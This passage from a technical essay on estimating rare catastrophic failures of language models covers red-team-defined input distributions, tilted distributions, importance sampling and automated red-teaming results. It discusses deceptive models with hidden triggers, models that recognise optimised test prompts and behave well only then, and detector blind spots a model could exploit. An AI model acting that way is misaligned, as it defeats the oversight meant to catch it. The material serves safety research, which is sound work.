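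The Alignment Research Center concedes much of this. It warns that failing prompts found in random text may be highly unrealistic and may represent only a small fraction of those a model would meet in practice. It still thinks that making a model safer on random inputs might make it safer in use. That is possible, but a penalty on R(D) would mostly reward other changes. Suppose a model fails on one random prompt in a trillion for reasons unrelated to the five-token phrase. Those failures contribute about 250 billion times as much to R(D) as the phrase does. Penalising the logarithm of R(D) does not help, because removing the phrase hardly changes R(D) or its logarithm.

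Longer inputs make the problem worse. Another member of Hilton's audience pointed out that realistic threats are interactive, and that the trigger builds up over many exchanges. Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle whole sequences of model outputs, including any programs the model runs, and called this "kind of scarily ambitious".

### When the detector is wrong more often than the model

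The failure detector has its own error rate, which matters more as the failures become rarer. Suppose that a deceptive model causes a catastrophe on a share r of D's prompts, that the detector catches each catastrophe with probability c, and that it also fires by mistake on a share a of prompts. Then R(D) is approximately

- r · c + a for the deceptive model,
- a for a benign one.

The two models are easy to tell apart only if r · c is much larger than a.

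The detector can be useful even if it misses most catastrophes. When asked whether it had to be robust, the Alignment Research Center replied that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be fine. If the model causes such a catastrophe on one prompt in a billion, R(D) is then 10⁻¹⁵ plus the false alarm rate, which a good enough estimator could in principle distinguish from the false alarm rate alone. But if the detector has no chance of recognising some catastrophe, a model that knew of it could cause it without increasing R(D).

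False alarms are the bigger problem, and the weaker the detector, the rarer they must be. In this example, a has to be far below 10⁻¹⁵. If the estimator can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, the two values of R(D) must differ by more than a factor of a million to guarantee the right verdict, so a has to be below about 10⁻²¹. The Alignment Research Center compares the danger to adversarial images, which cause an image classifier to detect something that is not there. Some harmless actions might trigger the detector in the same way.

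Wu and Hilton's experiments show how easily a harmless model can meet a loose definition of failure. They counted a model as failing when it produced one particular token next. The models had no hidden aims, yet they produced the target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens in this range, so the figures are not typical of all tokens. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁹, such accidents would be a million times as common as caught catastrophes, which occur at a rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

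Wu and Hilton therefore say that the proposal needs a very demanding definition of catastrophe, one that a model could not meet "by accident". A wide D makes this harder because it includes every strange request, such as a prompt that contains a complete plan for an attack and asks the model to correct the spelling. A benign model might correct it, and a detector that sees only the reply would count that as a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center allows for a detector that also reads the prompt, which could help.

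A stricter definition also has a drawback, since it lowers c along with a. The Center's default picture is instead a cautious detector that flags any part of an action it cannot interpret. That would catch more disguised catastrophes but also raise more false alarms, and a wide D would add to them by producing many odd replies that the detector could misinterpret.

### Which replies are still hopes

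One reply to the arithmetic is that the reason for a probability should matter more than its size. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes selecting a model for which researchers cannot explain why it would ever behave catastrophically, "even hypothetically". Under this approach, a probability of 10⁻²⁴ is a warning if it comes from a mechanism in the model that would produce a catastrophe, and harmless if it comes from treating everything unexplained as random. Hilton adds that developers could sometimes define D by a condition even if they cannot produce a prompt that meets it. If they suspect a particular trigger, they can restrict D to prompts that contain it, so the trigger's probability is no longer tiny.

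Both replies depend on an estimator that can find the relevant structure in a trained language model. Hilton said in his talk that his team had not shown that an estimator can do this in realistic settings, and that trained models are much harder than the randomly initialised networks the team was studying at the time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to catch disguised catastrophes with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one that looks harmless because the model chose it to look that way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold. ARC's earlier essay explains that this work is a low priority because researchers are more likely to fail at estimating the probability of catastrophe than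 at finding a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. *A Mike's-Eye View* treats definitions as a more serious problem, and calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

The same account says that the Alignment Research Center usually states its central conjecture about estimation for inputs from a well-defined distribution that is easy to sample, such as uniform random tokens. The distribution the author cares about most is closer to "plausible inputs for GPT-6". The Center has spent very little time on such distributions, although the author thinks the problem has recently become a series of bounded technical questions. In practice, Hilton expects developers to run the estimator while also optimising D to bring out rare failures, rather than rely on a fixed wide distribution.

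## The case for letting a red team or an optimiser define the distribution

A distribution that covers every prompt puts most of its probability on prompts nobody would send. A red team starts from prompts that seem likely to cause trouble, and usually produces a list of prompts that make the model fail. The Alignment Research Center instead proposes using the team's procedure itself as the distribution D on which failures are penalised.

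### A red team as a random process

Every red-teaming procedure involves random choices, such as which request it starts from, how it rewords the request, or which token a text generator picks, so a second run would produce different prompts. The procedure therefore defines a distribution D over prompts, and R(D) is the probability that one attempt produces a failure. The Alignment Research Center describes such a procedure as a function that turns random noise into prompts.

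A red team that makes 10,000 attempts and finds no failures can say with 95 per cent confidence only that R(D) is below about 0.0003. It could be 10⁻⁷ or zero. If it is 10⁻⁷, the team had one chance in a thousand of seeing a failure, but attackers who run the same procedure 100 million times should expect ten. When the red team defines D, R(D) measures how many attempts an attacker using the team's methods would need per failure, which is 1/R(D) on average, but it does not predict how many incidents ordinary users will cause.

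A list of prompts cannot supply this information. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and passes on every prompt in the list, its failure probability is zero under any distribution confined to the list. The team has to define a broader distribution that gives some probability to failing prompts nobody has found yet.

### Prompts written by a generator

Nobody can rerun a group of human experts a million times or calculate the probability that they would write a particular sentence. A practical substitute is a language model that writes prompts from scratch or alters real ones. Wu and Hilton drew each token of a prompt independently in their experiments, but they suggest using a separate generative model to get more realistic distributions.

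Some estimators require a developer to know more about the generator than others. Naive sampling and activation extrapolation need only a supply of prompts. Importance sampling also needs the probability of each sampled prompt under D, because it reweights the prompts by a ratio of probabilities. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if someone can compute those ratios.

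An ordinary language model provides both, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note. It writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole prompt is the product of its token probabilities:

D(x) = D(x₁) · D(x₂ | x₁) · D(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

This breaks down when the generator works in hidden stages, for instance if it drafts a plan, writes a prompt and passes it to a second model for editing. Many different plans can lead to the same prompt, and its probability is a sum over all of them, which is usually too long to compute. A developer can avoid the sum by treating the random choices themselves as the input. If z stands for all those choices and g(z) is the prompt they produce, then

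R(D) = Pr[C(M(g(z))) = 1],

and the probability of each z is known. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) mentions a similar construction, in which a generator turns random noise into structured inputs and the estimator analyses generator and model as a single network. The estimator then has to cope with the generator's complexity as well as the model's.

Many prompt generators discard the least likely tokens at every step to keep the text fluent. This gives some prompts a probability of zero, so a failure on them adds nothing to the penalty, however good the estimator is.

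### Training the distribution against the model

A developer can go further and adjust D during training. *Competing with sampling* sets out a scheme with two sides, in which one optimiser changes D to raise the failure probability while another changes the model M to lower it:

min over M, max over D, of Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x ~ D.

With a fixed D, a group of prompts with probability 10⁻⁸ keeps that probability throughout training, so failures on those prompts continue to add little to the penalty. In the two-sided scheme, D can shift probability to prompts where the model still fails.

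The Alignment Research Center calls this a starting point and names two main obstacles: a smarter model could learn to fool the failure detector, and sampling is far too slow when failures are rare. Slow estimation also makes D harder to optimise, because if every estimate is zero, the optimiser has no information about which change to D would raise the true value.

The essay adds that D may need to include distributions that nobody can sample from. Its example is a model that misbehaves when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. Developers would want to train this behaviour away without first solving the challenge. A text generator cannot produce such prompts unless it can find the factors, so developers would need an estimator that works from a description of the prompts.

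### Why unconstrained optimisation ends with one prompt

If the optimiser can choose any distribution D, it can maximise R(D) by putting all the probability on the worst prompt. This is because R(D) is the average over D of f(x), the model's failure probability on prompt x, and an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, made this point about image classifiers and noted that the scheme then becomes ordinary adversarial training. Korbak and colleagues showed the same for language models trained to produce high-scoring text. All the probability goes to the text with the highest score, or to several texts if they tie, even when the search is perfect and the score measures exactly what the developer wants.

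If the model's replies involve no randomness, an optimiser can bring R(D) to 1 by putting all of D's probability on one failing prompt. Spreading D over every failing prompt would also give 1, so the objective doesn't favour doing so. Training fixes the model on the one prompt, the optimiser finds another, and the process repeats. A method for estimating small probabilities is unnecessary here, because running the model once on the chosen prompt shows whether it fails.

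### Keeping D close to a base distribution

The standard remedy charges D for moving away from a fixed base distribution p, such as the output of an untrained prompt generator. (The base p need not match the deployment distribution P.) The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(D‖p) = Σ D(x) · log[D(x)/p(x)].

It is zero when D equals p, and infinite if D gives any probability to a prompt that p rules out. Let s(x) be a score that is higher for prompts on which the model is closer to failing. The optimiser now maximises

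J(D) = E[s(x)] − T · KL(D‖p), where x ~ D,

and the developer sets T, often called the temperature. The solution is

D*(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) over all prompts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get

s(x) = T · log[D*(x)/p(x)] + T · log Z.

Substituting this into J(D) cancels p, leaving

J(D) = T · log Z − T · KL(D‖D*).

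Only the last term depends on D. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J(D) is largest when D equals D*. D* is called a tilted distribution because it reweights p towards inputs with high scores.

Wu and Hilton state this result in a footnote and use tilted distributions as proposals for importance sampling. They reweight the samples, so their estimate is still for the original distribution. In the two-sided scheme, the developer penalises failures under D* itself, which changes how much each failure counts.

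Dong and colleagues prevented collapse by rewarding entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. On a finite set of inputs, this amounts to using a uniform p. A uniform p may suit small changes to an image, but for prompts it would pull D towards random strings of tokens, so a language model is a more sensible choice of p.

### Three prompts at a high and a low temperature

Suppose there are only three possible prompts. Their base probabilities and scores are in the table, with the tilted distribution at two temperatures.

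| Prompt | Score s | Base p | D* at T = 5 | D* at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.032 |
| Unusual request | 2 | 0.099 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| Forged administrator message | 5 | 0.001 | 0.0026 | 0.777 |

At T = 0.5, the three weights before dividing by Z are 0.9 · e⁰ = 0.9, 0.099 · e⁴ ≈ 5.4 and 0.001 · e¹⁰ ≈ 22.0. They add up to 28.3, so the forged message's share is 22.0/28.3, or 0.777. At T = 5 the distribution stays close to the base. At T = 0.1 the forged message would have all but about one part in a hundred billion of the probability, so the distribution would effectively collapse onto that message.

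At T = 0.5, D* achieves J = 1.67. Putting all the probability on the forged message would raise the average score to 5, but subtracting 0.5 × 6.9 would leave J = 1.55. Leaving the base unchanged would give J = 0.2.

If the model fails only on the forged message, its failure probability is 0.001 under the base distribution and 0.777 under the second tilted distribution, so sampling from the latter provides plenty of failures to train on.

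### What tilting cannot change

The simplest score is the failure detector's own output, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the model's replies are not random and the optimiser always finds the exact D*, the highest value of J is

T · log Z = T · log[1 + R(p) · (e^(1/T) − 1)].

This expression depends on the model only through R(p), the model's failure probability under the fixed base, so minimising it is another way of penalising R(p). When T is high, the expression is close to R(p) itself. When T is so low that R(p) · e^(1/T) is much larger than 1, the expression is close to 1 + T · log R(p), so minimising it amounts to penalising log R(p).

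The base still determines which failures training addresses first. Suppose one failing group has a base mass of 10⁻⁵, another has 10⁻⁸, and both have a score of 1. Tilting multiplies both masses by the same factor, so the first group remains a thousand times heavier. The second can make up a large part of D* only after training has removed the first, and only if T is low enough. At T = 0.054, it would then make up about half of D*.

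A graded score, such as how severe a failure is or how close the model comes to producing a bad output on a prompt, can change the order. Wu and Hilton use closeness for their proposals, measured by the score (logit) that the model gives the unwanted token. But the developer then has to choose what to grade and could choose wrongly, since the prompts on which a model comes close to failing in one way may be far from those on which it fails in another.

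### What automated red teams cover

These formulas assume that the optimiser finds the best distribution. Recent experiments suggest that trained attackers become much narrower than they need to be.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model against a smaller defending model that was itself learning to refuse. The attacker's reward depended only on whether each attack succeeded. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same harmful request. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen by 37 to 39 per cent in three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4 per cent or less to between 58 and 85 per cent. One general style of attack grew from 14 to 63 per cent of all successes.

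The attacks also got longer, which by itself lowers this measure of spread. Among attacks of similar length, the loss falls to about 30 per cent. The test covered only 26 requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause of the narrowing by repeating the training with a defender that never changed. The attacker narrowed sooner, keeping 50 per cent of its spread after 12 updates, compared with 89 per cent against a learning defender. After 24 updates, it kept 52 and 55 per cent respectively. So attacks can narrow even when the defender doesn't change. Tava attributes the narrowing to rewarding only successful attacks, since attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed and training kept reinforcing them.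 Tava ran each version of the experiment only once.

Tava's training included a penalty for divergence from the untrained attacker, with a weight of 0.005. This corresponds loosely to a very low T, but the two are not directly comparable because the training rescales rewards and applies the penalty token by token.

The low weight probably does not explain all of the narrowing. With a score of 0 or 1, an exact tilt would keep successful attacks in their original proportions. In the run with the unchanging defender, successful attacks had at least 79 per cent of the spread of all attacks in each of the first 12 updates. Selecting the untrained attacker's successes should therefore have reduced the spread by at most about a fifth, but the trained attacker's spread fell by nearly half. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different requests, but it suggests that training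 missed much of the variety that its objective allowed.

Attackers can also narrow to a few kinds of harm. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers trained with several standard methods, including one with a novelty bonus, ended up writing prompts in a single hazard category. The paper's own method, which moves the attacker from easy targets to harder ones, reached 6 of 11 categories. However, counting categories can miss narrowing within them. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the mix of attack styles became more even while attacks within each style grew more alike.

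Directly rewarding variety helps, but not reliably. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a term that favoured attacks unlike a reference set. Attacks then succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of request used in training and more often on other kinds, and the successful attacks became more varied. But with some settings, the same term made training collapse. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), which tried to learn a worst-case distribution, also found such training prone to instability, because the estimated gradients vary so much from one sample to the next.

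A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that an attacker's distribution covers many failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes many automated attacks as "strong but narrow" and says that evaluations often give coverage too little attention. A developer who uses a trained attacker as D can limit the loss of coverage by drawing, say, one prompt in ten from the untrained generator, so that every prompt keeps at least a tenth of its probability under that generator.

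### Blind spots that remain

Mixing in the base distribution cannot help with prompts that it almost never produces. The Alignment Research Center concedes that a deceptive model might know of a future input that the red team has not thought of or cannot construct. For example, the model might pick a puzzle that it expects someone to solve, or rely on an obscure prediction about society. Tilting multiplies the base probability of such a prompt, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

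The input distribution D should draw on the model's information as well as the red team's. If the model can predict that it will receive a certain input, the estimate of failure should take that into account. This is a research goal, and it depends on extracting that information even when the model has reason to hide it. The red team is in a better position with failures that don't require such foresight. Its procedure needs only a very small chance of producing the failing prompt, provided that the estimator can detect a chance that small.

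### Optimising towards the detector's mistakes

An optimised distribution puts more weight on prompts that trigger the detector's false alarms, which a fixed distribution includes only by chance. Suppose that under the base distribution, false alarms occur on one prompt in a billion and real catastrophes on one in a trillion. If the detector's score is always 0 or 1, tilting raises both rates by the same factor, so 99.9 per cent of the apparent failures in D* are harmless. Training would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless replies.

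If the optimiser produces concrete prompts, people can inspect them and correct the detector, so finding the detector's false alarms early has some value. Missed catastrophes are harder to handle because nothing flags them for inspection. The Alignment Research Center hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection, still an undeveloped idea, will supply a second detector, A, which returns 1 when an output passes the first detector for an unusual reason. D would then maximise the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, and M would minimise it.

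### Comparing estimates when D keeps moving

Suppose the failure probability is 1 per cent under the first D and 2 per cent under a new D several training stages later. We cannot tell from these two figures alone whether the model has become worse or has improved while the attacker improved faster.

Tava had the reverse problem of measuring an attacker while the defender changed, so it tested every version of the attacker against the same untrained defender. At the end of the run with a learning defender, 84 per cent of attacks succeeded against the untrained defender, but only 57 to 65 per cent succeeded against the trained one. The figures come from different sets of requests, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the defender had learned. To measure changes in the model, a developer can save each version of D and estimate the failure rate of every version of the model on all of them.

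In theory, tilting is a simpler way to make estimates from different stages comparable. If p and T stay fixed and the score is 0 or 1, the failure probability under the exact D* depends only on R(p), even though D* moves. Real optimisers fall short of D* by an unknown amount that can change during training, so saved distributions are still necessary. At least one of them should be kept out of training, because a model can score well on an old D just by having learned the habits of the attacker that produced it.

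## Estimators that must find a failing prompt

After choosing D, a developer still has to estimate R(D) from a limited number of model runs. Importance sampling draws the prompts from a second distribution, the proposal q, and reweights them. It works well when q produces every important kind of failure, but if q misses one, the estimate is usually too low and the sample contains no sign of the error.

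### Drawing from q to measure D

Write D(x) and q(x) for the probability of prompt x under each distribution, and let fail(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

R(D) = Σ D(x) · fail(x) = Σ q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · fail(x),

where both sums run over all prompts. The second sum is an average over prompts drawn from q, so

R(D) = E[w(x) · fail(x)], where x ~ q and w(x) = D(x)/q(x).

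The ratio w(x) is the prompt's weight. To use the formula, a developer draws n prompts from q, runs the model on each, adds up the weights of the failing prompts and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals R(D), as long as q gives some probability to every failing prompt that D can produce.

Suppose that D draws each token of a prompt independently, and that the model fails when a prompt opens with "override" and ends with "now". Under D, each of these tokens has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at its position, so R(D) is 10⁻⁶. The developer picks a q that raises both probabilities to 1 in 10 and otherwise follows D. One prompt in 100 now fails, and each failing prompt has a weight of (0.001/0.1)² = 10⁻⁴. We expect 40 failures in 4,000 draws, which gives

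40 × 10⁻⁴ / 4,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The number of failures varies by about 6 from one run to the next, so the estimate is typically off by about 16 per cent. Naive sampling would need about 40 million prompts to be as accurate.

### When q misses a group of failures

Suppose that the model also fails when a prompt opens with "ignore" and ends with "please", and that each token has a probability of 3 in 1,000 under D. This second pair has a mass of 9 × 10⁻⁶, so R(D) is 10⁻⁵. The developer doesn't know about the second pair and uses the same q, under which the pair is slightly rarer than under D. On average, 4,000 draws from q contain 0.03 of these failures.

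About 34 runs in 35 therefore contain none of them and give an estimate of roughly 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value. The remaining run usually contains one, and its weight of about 1.2 is 12,000 times that of the other failures. That run gives an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, some 30 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a developer will probably do only one run.

A run that misses the second pair looks healthy. It has about 40 failures with equal weights, and the usual formula gives it a standard error of 16 per cent. Yang and colleagues split the true error into two parts. They derived the formula for replies to a fixed prompt, but the same algebra applies to prompts:

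variance / R(D)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of q's prompts that fail, and χ² measures how far q distorts the relative probabilities that failing prompts have under D. In the example, the first term contributes 0.025 and the second about 28, so the true standard error is about five times R(D). Almost all of the second term comes from prompts missing from a typical sample, so the check is least reliable when q's coverage is worst. In a small artificial example, Yang and colleagues found that most samples missed the neglected region and therefore severely underestimated χ².

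The ideal q would draw only failing prompts, in the same proportions as D. Every weight would then equal R(D), and a single draw would give the exact answer, but building this q requires already knowing R(D). A more practical safeguard is to mix some of the original distribution into the proposal, as Angell and colleagues do when sampling replies. If a tenth of the prompts come from D, no weight can exceed 10 and every failing prompt in D's support has some chance of appearing. This hardly helps with the second pair, which stays about as rare as it is under D. A much better proposal would favour one pair in half of its draws and the other pair in the rest.

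| Proposal q | Failures expected in 4,000 draws | Usual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| D itself (naive sampling) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Favours the first pair | 40 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Favours each pair in half the draws | 40 | about 10⁻⁵ |

Only q changes between the rows, so the true value is 10⁻⁵ in all of them, and q affects only the accuracy of the estimate. Changing D would change the true value. If D gave "override" and "now" a probability of 1 in 100 each, R(D) would rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the first pair's share of the penalty would rise from 10 to 92 per cent. A developer can accidentally replace D with q as the penalised distribution by leaving out the weights and penalising the raw failure rate among q's prompts.

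### Reweighting one token position at a time

In the example, the developer knew which tokens to favour. Wu and Hilton developed two methods that build q automatically. In their experiments, the model fails when it produces a particular target token t, and both methods favour prompts that raise the logit of t, Mₜ(x).

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives each position in the prompt its own distribution:

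qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ Dᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Dᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability under D of token xᵢ at position i, and sᵢ(xᵢ) is that token's average linear effect on the target logit. T is the temperature, as before. The scores depend on the surrounding tokens, which come from q, and q depends on the scores, so the method refines the two together:

1. Set every score to zero, which makes q the same as D.
2. Draw 256 prompts from q and run the model on them.
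3. Use the gradient of the target logit to approximate how much the logit would change if a given token stood at a given position. Do this for every token and position, and average over the 256 prompts.
4. Combine these averages with those from earlier batches, giving each batch 0.9 times the influence of the one after it.
5. Compute a new q from the combined scores and return to step 2, for 256 batches in all.

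Each batch gives an importance sampling estimate, using the q that produced it, and the final answer is the average of all 256.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 under D and a score of 3, while every other token scores 0. Its probability under q is 0.0018 at T = 5, 0.020 at T = 1 and 0.29 at T = 0.5. A low temperature produces the favoured failures more often, but failures that involve other tokens less often. For each distribution and model, Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures from 0.2 to 5 and kept the one that worked best on 100 target tokens that were more common and had known probabilities. The best temperature for ITGIS ranged from 0.3 to 5, so there is no safe default. A developer worried about one particular catastrophe may lack more common cases to tune on.

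The weights cause trouble in long prompts because a prompt's weight is the product of the ratios Dᵢ(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ) over all its positions. If every ratio in a 100-token prompt is 1.1, because q makes each token slightly too unlikely, the prompt's weight is about 14,000. Wu and Hilton's prompts had only 21 to 34 tokens.

ITGIS also has difficulty with failures that depend on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. If every token is equally likely at both positions, all tokens score the same on average, so the scores don't favour shifting q towards any of them. Chance might shift q towards one token at both positions, but q would then produce repeats of that token and few repeats of any other.

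### Walking through whole prompts

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores the prompt as a whole:

q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T).

This is the tilted distribution from the previous section, with the target logit as the score. Sampling from it directly is impractical, because the probabilities do not separate by position. The method instead takes a random walk through prompts that, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to q(x):

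1. Start from a prompt x drawn from D.
2. Pick a position at random and suggest a new token for it, favouring tokens that the gradient predicts will raise the target logit. Call the resulting prompt x′.
3. Compute A = [q(x′) · φ(x|x′)] / [q(x) · φ(x′|x)], where φ(x′|x) is the probability of suggesting x′ from x.
4. Move to x′ with probability A, or with certainty if A is above 1. Otherwise, stay at x.
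5. Repeat, discarding the early steps, which still depend on the starting prompt.

Step 3 needs only the ratio of two values of q, so the unknown constant that makes q's probabilities add up to one cancels. The constant is needed again for the weights, but Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same samples. After substituting it in, the estimate becomes

R̂(D) = Σ exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over failing samples / Σ exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over all samples.

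They run 32 walks side by side, discard the first 1,024 steps of each and keep the next 2,048, which gives 65,536 samples.

The walk can handle the example of the repeated token. If the prompt ends in "cat", changing the token before it to "cat" raises that prompt's logit, so the walk will probably accept the change. In Wu and Hilton's tests, ITGIS did better on the smallest of three models and MHIS on the largest. They believe this is because larger models respond more to interactions between tokens.

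However, the walk can get stuck because it changes one token at a time. To go from "override … now" to "ignore … please", it has to pass through prompts that contain neither pair and do not fail. At a low temperature, it will rarely accept such a step, and several walks may all settle in the same group of failures. Yang and colleagues report a similar problem with the sampler of Dorman and colleagues, which also makes local changes to a text. The sampler found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues were testing a competing method, though, on events they had chosen themselves.

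### Reaching a rare failure in stages

An older approach replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied one such method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to image classifiers. Adapted to prompts, the method would start with, say, 1,000 prompts from D and score each by how close the model comes to failing. It would then set a threshold that a tenth of them exceed, discard the rest, and copy the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again. A random walk would vary the copies while keeping them above the threshold. If six such rounds reached the point of failure, the estimate would be (1/10)⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

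The method works only if the score rises gradually on the way to a failure. It is also harder to use on text than on images, because a prompt can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. The Alignment Research Center thinks the method could be adapted to language models but points out that it would still have to find failing prompts.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo suits text better because it works token by token. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), an earlier paper by Zhao, Brekelmans and two colleagues, describes the method for language models. The method generates many texts in parallel, dropping unpromising ones, copying promising ones and adjusting the weights to match. A learned "twist" function estimates how promising an unfinished text is. The ideal twist would give the probability that the finished text will be a failure. Yang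 and colleagues observe that the ideal twist's value for an empty text is the overall failure probability, the quantity to be estimated. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

The twist therefore has to be learned, and Yang and colleagues say learning it for a simple yes-or-no failure requires examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe twisted sequential Monte Carlo as a more advanced version of their own importance sampling methods, but they did not test it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it might have done better.

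Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the training step in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by sampling only from the original language model. Their method periodically moves its sampling budget to unfinished texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks, with small and large models.

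Yang and colleagues build their proposal q by changing the model's weights until failures become common. They guide this change with a surrogate, a signal that is available even when no failure has occurred. For example, if the failure is an AI agent obtaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing a delete command, since the failure always includes one. This surrogate wastes some effort on samples with a delete command but no elevated permissions. A surrogate that ignores some kinds of failure is more harmful, because q may give those failures too little probability.

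On GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, this method estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even after counting the compute used to train the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. Most of these events, such as the appearance of a particular token, were far simpler than a real catastrophe.

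The methods of Liu and Yang and their colleagues estimate the chance of a bad reply to a fixed prompt. If a language model writes D's prompts, these methods could in principle estimate R(D) by treating the prompt and the reply as one text. The search would then have to succeed over a longer text, and the weights could vary more.

### What training on the estimate does

To see what a penalty on R̂(D) rewards, let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x. The identity gives R(D) as the average of w(x) · f(x) over q. R(D) does not depend on q, so a developer can hold q fixed while computing the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters:

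∇R̂(D) = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ).

Only sampled prompts contribute to the gradient, and those on which f is close to zero usually contribute almost nothing, so in practice the gradient comes from the failing prompts sampled from q. The Alignment Research Center calls this "essentially just adversarial training". If the model's replies are deterministic, f jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so the developer needs a smooth substitute, such as the gap between the target logit and the highest other logit. Near misses then contribute too, but only if they are sampled.

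The penalty differs from ordinary adversarial training only in its weights. In the last row of the table, q produces about 20 failing prompts from each pair. Ordinary adversarial training would usually weight all 40 equally, but the penalty gives each prompt from the second pair nine times as much weight, because that pair is nine times as common under D. D therefore determines how much each failure that q produces influences training, relative to the others.

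The equivalence also means that red-teaming methods can help with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton's walk borrows its gradient step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Tit and Furon's *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* similarly uses adversarial attacks to guide importance sampling for image classifiers. Its estimates were accurate on two sets of small images, but Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method relies on effective attacks and cannot handle very high-dimensional data, such as the larger images in ImageNet.

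Training on the prompts that q finds may also fix failures on similar prompts that q missed, but the developer cannot count on this. Wu and Hilton note that robustness to one search method generally transfers poorly to another. The proposal q also has to change as the model does, or it will keep producing prompts that no longer cause failures.

Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem in RePULSe. They keep retraining the second model, which proposes bad replies, so that it finds the faults the main model still has. In limited tests, training it to find the original model's faults instead worked less well. Their training objective also penalises the second model for leaving out kinds of bad reply, so that it doesn't find only one or two kinds.

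Yang and colleagues instead control coverage by penalising a proposal q for concentrating too heavily on the failures it has already found. They do this because samples from q can measure that concentration far more reliably than they can measure what q has missed. They concede that the penalty cannot recover failures that the surrogate systematically ignores.

### Failures that stay invisible

If a search never finds a group of failures, the group adds nothing to the estimate or its gradient, however much mass D gives it. Raising λ does not help, because λ only multiplies the estimate. This weakens the case for a very wide D. If D covers every prompt, every failing prompt counts towards R(D), but with these estimators a failure affects training only if q can also reach it.

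A failure can be hard to find when inputs that come close to triggering it don't raise the target logit. Take Hilton's model that misbehaves in 2032, and suppose its behaviour changes only when three details of an article are all convincing. An article with two convincing details then scores no higher than one with none, so the target logit can't guide the search. The search would do no better than naive sampling, which would usually find no failures here. Neurons that respond to single details might still hold partial evidence, but a search guided only by the output would not use it.

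A deceptive model may also detect the search. Prompts that an optimiser has altered token by token often look strange, and the model might classify them as tests and behave well. It could then pass on every prompt the search produces but still fail on natural prompts in D.

In the hardest cases, finding a failing prompt is computationally infeasible. Wu and Hilton use the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random but depends entirely on the text. Nobody knows how to find an input with a given hash much faster than by guessing. Suppose a model fails whenever the hash of its prompt begins with 60 zeros. If D produces varied enough prompts, about one in 2⁶⁰ will fail, so R(D) is roughly 10⁻¹⁸. Anyone who knows how the model works can calculate this by treating each bit as a coin toss. Importance sampling would almost certainly return zero,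 because no known q makes these failures noticeably more common.

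## Estimators that extrapolate from sampled activations

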